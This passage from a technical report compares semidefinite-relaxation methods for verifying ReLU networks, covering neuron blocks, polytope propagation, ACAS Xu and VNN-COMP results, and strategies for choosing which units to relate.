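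The scalar constraints alone, without blocks, provide most of the advantage over the other tools. They make the interval for the first output 45% narrower than NNV's and 51% narrower than α-CROWN's. Computing the ten bounds for one network this way takes 83 seconds, much longer than with either tool.

Some of the 30% may also come from turning w(v − w) ≥ 0 into an equation, which happens even with blocks of one unit and so does not depend on relations between units. Khalife and colleagues do not report a run with s_max = 1, which would have measured this effect separately.

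They do not report exact output ranges either, so it is unclear how much looseness remains. However, the tightest program gives an upper bound of 93.1 on the true average width of the first output. The scalar constraints give a width of 182.2, of which at least 89.1 is therefore looseness. The blocks removed 54.0, which is at most 61% of that looseness (own deduction).

### Polytope propagation as another use of computing time

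Polytope propagation, mentioned in the background section, tightens the hidden units' intervals one layer at a time by confining each layer's post-activations to a polytope. Each face of the polytope is an upper bound on a weighted sum of the post-activations, and computing that bound takes one semidefinite program. For every unit in the next layer, the verifier keeps the overlap between the interval the polytope allows and the one from interval arithmetic.

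In this experiment, Khalife and colleagues bounded each post-activation individually, as well as 25 weighted sums of the post-activations. The coefficients of each sum are the entries of a right-singular vector of the next layer's weight matrix. These sums matter most for the next layer because the matrix amplifies them most.

Suppose the earlier two-unit network has a second layer containing a third unit with pre-activation v_3 = w_1 + w_2 − 3 (own example). Since w_1 and w_2 each lie between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic puts v_3 between −3 and 1, so the third unit is unstable. Its incoming weights are (1, 1), so the leading right-singular vector points in the direction of w_1 + w_2. The program with only the scalar constraints bounds that sum above by 2.41, and therefore v_3 by −0.59. The third unit is always inactive, and the verifier can delete it. The propagation uses a relation between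 units 1 and 2 without grouping them in a block.

On the ACAS Xu networks, propagation reduced the average width of the hidden units' intervals by 39.3% in the fifth layer and 61.9% in the sixth, compared with interval arithmetic. It also made the output intervals 27% to 30% narrower than with blocks alone, about the same improvement as the blocks had made over the scalar constraints.

The final program took 258 seconds, slightly longer than the previous 239. This is surprising, because tighter intervals should stabilise more units and make the program smaller. Perhaps few additional units became stable, or the solver needed more steps. The paper reports neither number.

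The 258 seconds exclude the propagation. Its semidefinite programs took an average of 0.03 seconds each in the first layer and 14.2 seconds each in the sixth. Without pruning, a layer of 50 units needs 100 programs for the individual units and 25 or 50 more for the singular vectors, depending on whether the verifier bounds them in one direction or both. The sixth layer therefore takes 30 to 36 minutes if the programs run one after another. If the time per program grows smoothly from layer to layer, the whole propagation takes roughly 40 to 70 minutes per network (own estimate).

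Adding blocks to the ten output programs takes about 38 minutes per network, which is broadly similar to the time propagation takes here. But propagation runs only once per network and input box, while blocks add time to every bound. Proving property 1 on one network requires only one bound, and blocks add less than four minutes to it. For another controller, Khalife and colleagues bounded the outputs in 360 directions. At the ACAS Xu times, blocks would add 23 hours to that many bounds, while the propagation time would stay the same (own arithmetic).

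Propagation is also easier to speed up with more processors, because the programs within a layer are independent. Khalife and colleagues ran them in parallel. Other tools can also use the hidden-unit intervals that propagation produces. When Khalife and colleagues gave these intervals to α-CROWN, the output intervals it computed became about 33% narrower. A block, by contrast, improves only the bound for which the solver chose its multipliers.

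### Relations between units in the hidden layers

The measured times support Khalife and colleagues' view that blocks would make the hidden-layer programs much slower. If blocks made each program in the sixth layer 29 times slower, we estimate that the layer would take 14 to 17 hours instead of about half an hour. But they report no run with blocks in the hidden layers, so we cannot check their judgement that the improvement would typically be too small to justify the extra time. They prefer to use blocks in the final output computation, where there are only a few programs and the combination gave the tightest bounds of the methods they could feasibly run.

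Another result suggests that relations between units can help a great deal in the hidden layers. Khalife and colleagues also tried adding bounds on sums and differences of two post-activations to the polytopes. In the deepest layer, this reduced the average interval width by about 96% to 98% compared with interval arithmetic, while the standard propagation reduced it by 61.9%. The intervals were therefore on average about 10 to 19 times narrower than with the standard propagation (own calculation).

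The paper does not report the output widths or the running time for this version. At 14.2 seconds each, the 4,900 additional programs for all pairs in the sixth layer would take about 19 hours of solver time (own arithmetic). Using only some of the pairs would reduce this time but would require choosing which units to relate, as forming blocks does.

### Comparisons that the experiment leaves out

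A test of polytope propagation without blocks would be especially useful. If the two improvements are independent, the first output would have an average width of about 132, almost the same as the 128.2 with blocks alone. Each bound would take about eight seconds after the propagation (own estimate). However, tight intervals may already exclude some of the impossible values that blocks exclude. In that case, propagation alone would give an average width below 132, and adding blocks afterwards would narrow the intervals by less than 30%.

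The experiment also uses only one block size limit. We can estimate solver times for other limits with the formula from the section on program size, which came close to the measured slowdown once N2 was eliminated. Starting from the 8.3 seconds without blocks, the formula gives about 37 seconds per bound for blocks of two units, 87 for blocks of five and 700 for blocks of 20 (own calculation, before pruning). Testing blocks of two and five would therefore together have added only about half as much solver time as the run with blocks of ten. If blocks of five kept most of the 30% improvement, they would be a much better choice.

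The paper does not name its grouping rule or compare two rules, so the experiment gives no evidence for or against grouping by layer, similarity or sequential order. Khalife and colleagues state that their code repository contains all parameter values, so it is the place to start for reproducing the run.

All 45 networks have the same architecture and perform the same task, and the reported widths come from one input box. The table contains only averages, which could hide networks where blocks made little difference. A network with hundreds of inputs or much wider layers could give a different trade-off between width and time.

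### Tools that can split the input box

The comparison with NNV, α-CROWN and CORA uses single-pass bounds, but complete verifiers can also use branch and bound, which divides the input box into smaller boxes or treats a unit's active and inactive states as separate cases. With enough time, they can prove or disprove any property of a ReLU network.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 ACAS Xu instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Properties 1 to 4 account for 180 of these, one for each combination of property and network. The other six properties each apply to a single network.

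| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 98.9% |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 95.2% |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 49.5% |

α,β-CROWN adds splitting to α-CROWN. It won the 2026 competition overall and had also placed first the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries single-pass bounds, including those of α-CROWN, without splitting.

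The competition results also include times for individual instances. Judging by their order and results, the first 45 appear to be property 1 on the 45 networks. PyRAT proved each in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, and CORA in 2.1 to 7.8 seconds. NNV proved 44. SuperSimple proved none, so single-pass bounds of the α-CROWN type seem too loose for this property.

CORA's single-pass intervals were about 56 times as wide as the tightest ones from Khalife and colleagues, yet with splitting and other refinements it proved the property on every network within eight seconds. Computing a single bound with blocks takes 239 seconds on average, twice the competition's time limit. In the competition, CORA and PyRAT ran on machines with graphics processors, so the times are not directly comparable, but hardware is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

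The two tasks also differ. In a competition instance, the verifier must decide whether an output can cross a fixed limit, while Khalife and colleagues computed the tightest limit that their program could prove. A complete verifier can find a tight range by trying several limits, but it may have to check many more cases when the limit is close to the true maximum.

ACAS Xu also favours splitting because it has only five inputs. Halving every input range once gives 32 smaller boxes, but would give more than a million with 20 inputs. Blocks may therefore be more competitive on networks with many inputs (own deduction), but Khalife and colleagues did not test them on such a network.

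The ReluSplitter benchmark makes networks from ACAS Xu and three other benchmarks harder to verify by rewriting them to compute the same function with more unstable units. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its instances, while PyRAT solved 78% and NNV 48%. It would be a demanding test for blocks, since pruning would remove fewer units.

### Combining splitting with the semidefinite program

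Khalife and colleagues also use splitting. They report proofs of properties 1, 3 and 4 for all the networks to which these apply, but not of property 2, which *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* found to be false for some of the networks.

Properties 3 and 4 require that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. For every input in the box, at least one of the other four scores must be no higher than the "clear of conflict" score. Khalife and colleagues subtract the "clear of conflict" score from each of the others and take a weighted sum of the four differences, with nonnegative weights. If the program proves that this sum is never positive, and at least one weight is above zero, the four differences cannot all be positive, so the property holds.

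The same weights must work for every input in the box, which may be impossible even when the property is true. If so, they split the box and repeat the proof on each part with new weights. The computationally intensive polytope propagation needs to run only once, because hidden-unit intervals that are valid for the whole box are valid for every part of it. The paper does not say how many parts these proofs needed, how long they took or whether they used blocks.

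Instead of using blocks, a user could split the box into smaller boxes and bound each one without blocks. Computing one bound with blocks takes as long as computing about 29 bounds without them, nearly enough for the 32 boxes produced by halving all five input ranges. The largest of the 32 upper bounds is a valid upper bound for the whole box. Khalife and colleagues do not report how it would compare with the bound from blocks.

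## Experiments on choosing which units to relate

Nobody has published a comparison of grouping rules for semidefinite blocks, but researchers have varied the choice of units in other relaxations. Much of this work concerns linear relaxations, which enclose each ReLU between straight lines. These relaxations can also include linear inequalities that involve several units at once, which requires choosing the groups of units.

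### How a linear relaxation relates a group

*Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, by Tang, Zheng and Liu, describes how the verifier PRIMA relates a group of k units. PRIMA first bounds the group's pre-activations jointly, with limits on each one and on their sums and differences. It then splits this region by the signs of the pre-activations, into up to 2ᵏ parts. Within each part, every unit is either always active or always inactive, so every ReLU is linear. PRIMA then approximates the convex hull of all the parts, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. The faces of the resulting set give the new inequalities.

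The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows how strong such a group can be. Its pre-activations satisfy v_1 + v_2 = 2x_1 and v_1 − v_2 = 2x_2, so |v_1| + |v_2| is at most 2. A ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input, so w_1 + w_2 ≤ 2 holds in every part and therefore on the exact convex hull. This bound equals the true maximum, while a semidefinite block with the same two units gives a bound of 2.31 and linear programming without groups gives 3 (own calculation).

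The group does better because it uses a joint limit on v_1 and v_2 that comes from the input set. The inequalities in a block hold for all pre-activations, so they cannot depend on this limit. But w_1 + w_2 ≤ 2 is a linear inequality, so a user could also add it to the semidefinite program.

### Large sets and small groups

The computation needed for convex hulls grows quickly with group size, so these tools keep the groups small. kPoly, which predates PRIMA, computes exact hulls. It partitions each layer into sets of at most five units and forms groups of up to three units inside each set. A layer of 100 units then has 20 sets and 200 of the 161,700 possible groups of three (own arithmetic). The groups in a set overlap, but units from different sets never share a group.

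PRIMA's approximate hulls take less time to compute, so it can use larger sets. By default, it uses sets of 70 units and groups of three. Any two groups share at most one unit, so a set of 70 has at most 805 of the 54,740 possible groups (own arithmetic). Tang and colleagues attribute a significant gain in precision over kPoly to the larger sets.

A semidefinite block corresponds to one of these sets, but it includes every pair of its units. Following PRIMA's design, blocks could instead be much larger and include only some of their pairs. This would be just as valid, but nobody has tried it.

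### Most groups turn out to be unnecessary

Tang and colleagues noticed that some groups are redundant because other groups already imply their inequalities. Their tool, FaGMR, tries to avoid computing hulls for such groups. For each unit, it estimates lower and upper bounds on the hull volume of every group containing that unit, without computing the hulls. It drops a group if its hull volume is certainly no smaller than that of a group already kept. If the new group's hull volume is certainly no larger than that of one of the kept groups, the new group replaces all of them. Otherwise, FaGMR keeps the new group alongside the others.

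In one example, five units have pre-activations between −1 and 1, −2 and 2, −1 and 1, −3 and 3, and −½ and ½. The rule keeps six of the ten pairs, and four of the six include the last unit, which has the narrowest interval. Narrow intervals give small volumes, so the rule tends to keep pairs that include such units (own deduction). This preference is questionable because a unit with a narrow interval allows only a small error anyway.

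The rule still saved time. The table compares it with PRIMA's default and with a version of PRIMA that uses every group of three units in a layer. Groups and times are averages per image:

| Network | Images | Every group | PRIMA's default | Volume rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 × 100 | 947 | 1,500 groups, 97 s, 891 proved | 338 groups, 62 s, 911 proved | 139 groups, 58 s, 911 proved |
| Digits, 6 × 200 | 972 | 1,600 groups, 107 s, 959 proved | 1,500 groups, 69 s, 958 proved | 877 groups, 58 s, 959 proved |
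| Photos, small convolutional | 471 | 3,000 groups, 49 s, 452 proved | 2,300 groups, 35 s, 452 proved | 1,400 groups, 24 s, 452 proved |
| Photos, medium convolutional | 312 | 15,400 groups, 650 s, 288 proved | 2,400 groups, 252 s, 295 proved | 1,800 groups, 224 s, 295 proved |
| Photos, residual | 161 | out of memory on most images | 7,000 groups, 408 s, 158 proved | 1,100 groups, 199 s, 158 proved |

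Using every group never proved more images than using the volume rule. It proved 20 fewer in the first row and 7 fewer in the fourth, matching the number of images on which it ran out of memory. On the residual network, the volume rule removed 84% of PRIMA's groups and halved the time without reducing the number of images proved.

These counts can miss differences between choices of groups. The tools verified about 95% to 99% of the images, so a better choice could not have raised the count much, and the bounds may have differed without changing which images were verified. The experiment also did not test the same number of randomly chosen groups. It therefore shows that most groups were unnecessary for these proofs, but not that volume is a good way to find the necessary ones.

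Most of the pair constraints that Fazlyab and colleagues tried did not tighten the bound, so the same may be true of the pairs in a block.

### Scored units against random units

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, relate only two or three units at a time. To score each unstable unit, they fix it in each of its linear pieces in turn, derive linear bounds on the network's output, and measure the width of the resulting output range. They then relate the two or three highest-scoring units in the layer with the largest total score. Two units give 4 new inequalities and three give 20. They use these inequalities to tighten the bounds throughout the network and can repeat the process up to ten times. They then use the verifier Marabou to try to finish the proof by splitting cases.

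The test set had 344 robustness queries on six networks with 280 to 800 hidden units. Each query had a time limit of almost four hours:

| Units related before splitting | Queries solved | Average time of solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 751 s |
| Two or three at a time, chosen at random from one layer | 273 | 261 s |
| Two or three at a time, chosen by score | 301 | 619 s |
| All runs of two or three consecutive unstable units | 94 | 4,622 s |

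(The average times cover different sets of queries, so a method that solves harder ones can look slower.)

This is the only experiment here that compares an informed choice of units with a random one. Compared with relating no units, the scored choice solved 99 more queries and the random choice solved 71 more. The difference of 28 comes entirely from two networks that contain operations such as maximum, sign, multiplication or softmax. Three networks used only leaky ReLUs, which scale negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero. On those three, the scored and random choices each solved 227 of 236 queries, compared with 156 when no units were related (own arithmetic).

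For networks close to ordinary ReLU networks, relating a few units helped a great deal, and it hardly mattered which ones. This may not carry over to blocks, because the random choice was already restricted to unstable units from a single layer, and the later case splitting could make up for a poor choice. Still, a test of grouping by cosine similarity would need to include random blocks of the same size as well as no blocks, because random blocks might do just as well as similar ones.

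The last row of the table resembles sequential grouping, except that the runs overlap. It did badly because the method is slow, as it has to optimise each inequality separately before using it. Blocks avoid that step because pair inequalities are known in advance. On the network with multiplication and softmax, the consecutive runs solved all 36 queries and the scored units solved 29, so using more relations can prove more when there is time to compute them.

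### What relations inside a layer cannot prove

For some networks, no choice of groups within a layer makes a linear relaxation exact. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove this even for a relaxation that relates all the units in each layer as tightly as possible.

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. Its first ReLU layer produces outputs (u_1, u_2), mapping the input (−1, −1) to (2, 0) and the input (−1, 1) to (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u_1 − 1| + |u_2 − 1|, whose true minimum over the inputs is 1. The convex hull of the first layer's outputs also contains the midpoint (1, 1). No input produces this point, but the relaxation has to include it, and the expression equals 0 there. Inequalities for later layers cannot remove the point because they do not involve the input. Scaling up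 the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

Relating several consecutive layers does not guarantee exactness either. Mao and colleagues insert layers that only copy their inputs, until the two important parts of the network are too far apart for one relation to cover. Only relations that span the whole network are always exact.

The theorem does not apply directly to semidefinite relaxations, which also keep averages of products. For the two outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2), the product u_1u_2 averages 0, whereas at their midpoint it is 1. But the scalar constraints do not use this difference. The rest of the network needs four units to compute the two absolute values. If all four output 0 in both cases, every scalar constraint still holds on average, and the network's output is 0 instead of at least 1.

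A block can exclude this average if it contains the units that compute max(0, u_1 − 1) and max(0, 1 − u_1), whose values we call v, w and v′, w′. With both outputs at 0, the product (w − v)(w′ − v′) is −1 in both cases, which violates a pair inequality. Other averages may remain feasible, so we cannot say how much the bound improves. But the two units have opposite weights, so their cosine similarity is −1, and grouping by similarity would tend to separate them (own calculations).

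### When no pair of units can help

A second example from Mao and colleagues computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x_2 + max(0, x_1 − x_2). The network has only one unstable unit, so a linear relaxation that groups only unstable units has nothing to group, and it gives an upper bound of 1.5. Mao and colleagues get the exact maximum, 1, by relating the ReLU's output to both pre-activations in its layer, including that of the stable unit that passes x_2 on.

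Blocks have the same limitation, because pruning removes the stable units first. The scalar constraints and interval bounds give a semidefinite bound of about 1.21, and no block can lower it. The following two imaginary cases show why (own calculation, rounded):

| Case | x_1 | x_2 | v = x_1 − x_2 | w | Output x_2 + w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.21 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| Second | 0.50 | 1.21 | −0.71 | 0 | 1.21 |
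| Average | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.21 |

The ReLU is correct in both cases, but each input exceeds its limit of 1 in one of them. The program allows this because it enforces x(1 − x) ≥ 0 only on average. Requiring the average of w(1 − x_1) to be nonnegative would rule this out, since the product is never negative in the real network but averages −0.07 here. The missing constraint relates a unit to its input, and several methods concentrate on relations of this kind.

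### Grouping the inputs of one unit

*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues, 2021) also partitions by weight, but it partitions the inputs of a single unit. It uses mixed-integer programs, which describe a ReLU exactly with a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on whether the unit is on. A solver first relaxes the problem by letting this variable take any value from 0 to 1, and a tighter relaxation leaves the solver fewer cases to search.

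The method splits a ReLU unit's weighted input sum into partial sums, one for each group of inputs, and bounds each partial sum separately. Using a single group gives the standard formulation, and using one group per input gives the tightest possible description of the unit when each input has its own fixed range.

In an example constructed for this report, the unit max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1.5) has both inputs between 0 and 1. At x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, its pre-activation is −0.5, so it outputs 0. At this point, the relaxation with one group allows any output up to 0.25, while the relaxation with two groups allows only 0.

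N groups have the same effect as 2ᴺ inequalities but need only N extra variables for each unit, so a moderate number of groups is a compromise between tightness and size. The result also depends on which inputs share a group. One of Tsay and colleagues' strategies makes all groups the same size. Their formulations solved 25% more problems within an hour than the standard formulation did and were on average 2.2 times as fast on the problems solved.

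This success is not evidence for grouping units by cosine similarity, which compares the whole weight vectors of two different units. Tsay and colleagues compare individual weights that enter the same unit. They also prove that merging two groups of inputs always loosens their relaxation, whereas merging two semidefinite blocks never loosens the semidefinite one.

### Adding products step by step

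In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio start from the layer-based semidefinite program of Batten and colleagues. They multiply pairs of valid linear inequalities and add the results as constraints on the averaged products. Some of these constraints, including w(1 − x_1) ≥ 0 from the example above, relate a unit to a value in the previous layer, and others relate two units in the same layer.

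Two successive layers of 100 units have 30,000 products of the first kind and 19,800 of the second (own arithmetic from the formulas in the paper). Lan and colleagues therefore add them in rounds:

1. For each unit, rank the inputs by the absolute value of their weights.
2. Choose a fraction, and add the products of the unit with that fraction of its inputs, starting with the largest weights.
3. Solve the program. If the bound proves the property, stop.
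4. Otherwise, increase the fraction and solve again, up to a set number of rounds.

The ranking assumes that an input with a large weight has a large influence on the unit. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with a unit whose two inputs have weights 0.5 and −1. Adding only the products for the input with weight −1 shrinks the set of allowed values almost as much as adding the products for both.

Lan and colleagues leave out the products between units in the same layer because, in their view, weights and biases do not clearly show which of these products matter. Khalife and colleagues assume the opposite when they suggest grouping units in a layer by how similar their weights are. The earlier examples are closer to Lan and colleagues' view, because a block helped some pairs with perpendicular weights and made no difference to one pair with identical weights.

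Lan and colleagues also discard the inequality (w_i − v_i)(w_j − v_j) ≥ 0, arguing that the program already implies it because the matrix of products has no negative eigenvalue. This holds when i and j are the same unit, since the product is then a square, but not when they are different units. In the two-unit network, the best matrix has no negative eigenvalue but violates this inequality, and adding the inequality tightens the bound (own deduction). The kind of relation that a block provides could therefore tighten their relaxation.

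The method raised the share of images proved robust from 35% to 70% for networks with about 1,000 units, and from 0% to 82% for networks with about 10,000. Boyer and colleagues saw no such gain when they added 10% of the products to layer pairs, but that fraction may be too small. Lan and colleagues can keep increasing the fraction until the proof succeeds or they reach the limit on rounds.

We could use the same schedule for blocks. We would first solve the program without blocks, then with sequential blocks of two, four and eight units, and stop as soon as the bound is good enough. Easy properties would then never require solving the program with large blocks (own deduction).

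### Inputs in a Euclidean ball

The benefit of relating units also depends on the shape of the input set. SDP-CROWN, a method from 2025, captures relations between units when the inputs lie in a Euclidean ball, which limits the sum of their squared changes. It uses bound propagation and takes far less computation than solving a semidefinite program. Its joint bound can be up to √n times tighter than bounds for separate units, where n is the number of units.

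A short calculation shows where such a factor can come from (own example). Suppose the pre-activations of n units satisfy v_1² + … + v_n² ≤ 1, and we want to bound the sum of the post-activations. Each unit can reach 1 on its own, so separate bounds give n. For a joint bound, take any positive number λ. Since (λw − 1)² is never negative,

w ≤ λw²/2 + 1/(2λ).

A ReLU also satisfies w² ≤ v². Adding up over all units gives

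w_1 + … + w_n ≤ λ/2 + n/(2λ).

The right side is smallest at λ = √n, where it equals √n. The bound is exact, because the sum reaches √n when every v_i is 1/√n. For 100 units, the bound is 10 instead of 100.

The proof uses one number, λ, for all the units and doesn't use any of their 4,950 pairs. It relies only on the ball constraint and on facts about single units, so a semidefinite program without blocks can also find it, and blocks would add nothing here. Khalife and colleagues measured their 30% improvement on a box, where each input has its own limits and no single constraint links them. The improvement might be smaller for a ball, but nobody has tested this.

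### Letting a solution choose the pairs

The score of Shmuel and Katz depends on the output that the user wants to bound, whereas sequential order and cosine similarity do not. A solution of the semidefinite program provides more information than that score, because it shows which impossible averages currently keep the bound loose.

An earlier method by Ma and Sojoudi (2020) generates new constraints iteratively, solving the full semidefinite program and a linear program in each round. Lan and colleagues doubt that this would scale. Repeated solving compares more favourably with using blocks, because on the ACAS Xu networks, solving the program once with blocks takes about as long as solving it 29 times without them.

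For pair inequalities, we suggest a simple but untested procedure. The user solves the program without blocks and uses the resulting matrix of averaged products to compute the four products of every pair. With 300 units, there are 179,400 of these products, but each takes little arithmetic. The user then adds the inequalities for the most negative products to the program and solves it again.

In the two-unit network, this procedure finds the right relation immediately. The four products average 1.21, 0.50, 0.50 and −0.21, and only the last, (w_1 − v_1)(w_2 − v_2), violates its inequality. It is also the only product of the two units that appears in the best proof the block allows. The procedure would add one multiplier, while a block adds four even in its reduced form.

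A negative product does not always mean that relating the two units will improve the bound. In the earlier network with three separate inputs, each feeding two identical units, the program without blocks has many equally good solutions. In one of them, all three inputs switch between 1 and −1 together, and the product w_1(w_4 − v_4) averages −1/2. But units 1 and 4 have different inputs, and relating them alone does not improve the bound, because in another equally good solution the inputs vary independently. Several rounds may therefore be necessary, and some of the added inequalities will be useless (own calculations).

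The choice of pairs also depends on which output is being bounded. For the ten bounds on an ACAS Xu network, the user would have to select pairs ten times, whereas one set of blocks works for all ten. In very deep networks, the solver may not return a reliable matrix. If the verifier splits the main matrix by layers, the selected pairs should stay within a layer, or the cliques will grow.

Users who prefer blocks could still group units by the size of each pair's violation in a first solution instead of by cosine similarity, putting the pairs with the largest violations in the same block, up to the size limit. Unlike cosine similarity, the size of a violation depends on the biases, the outgoing weights and the input set.
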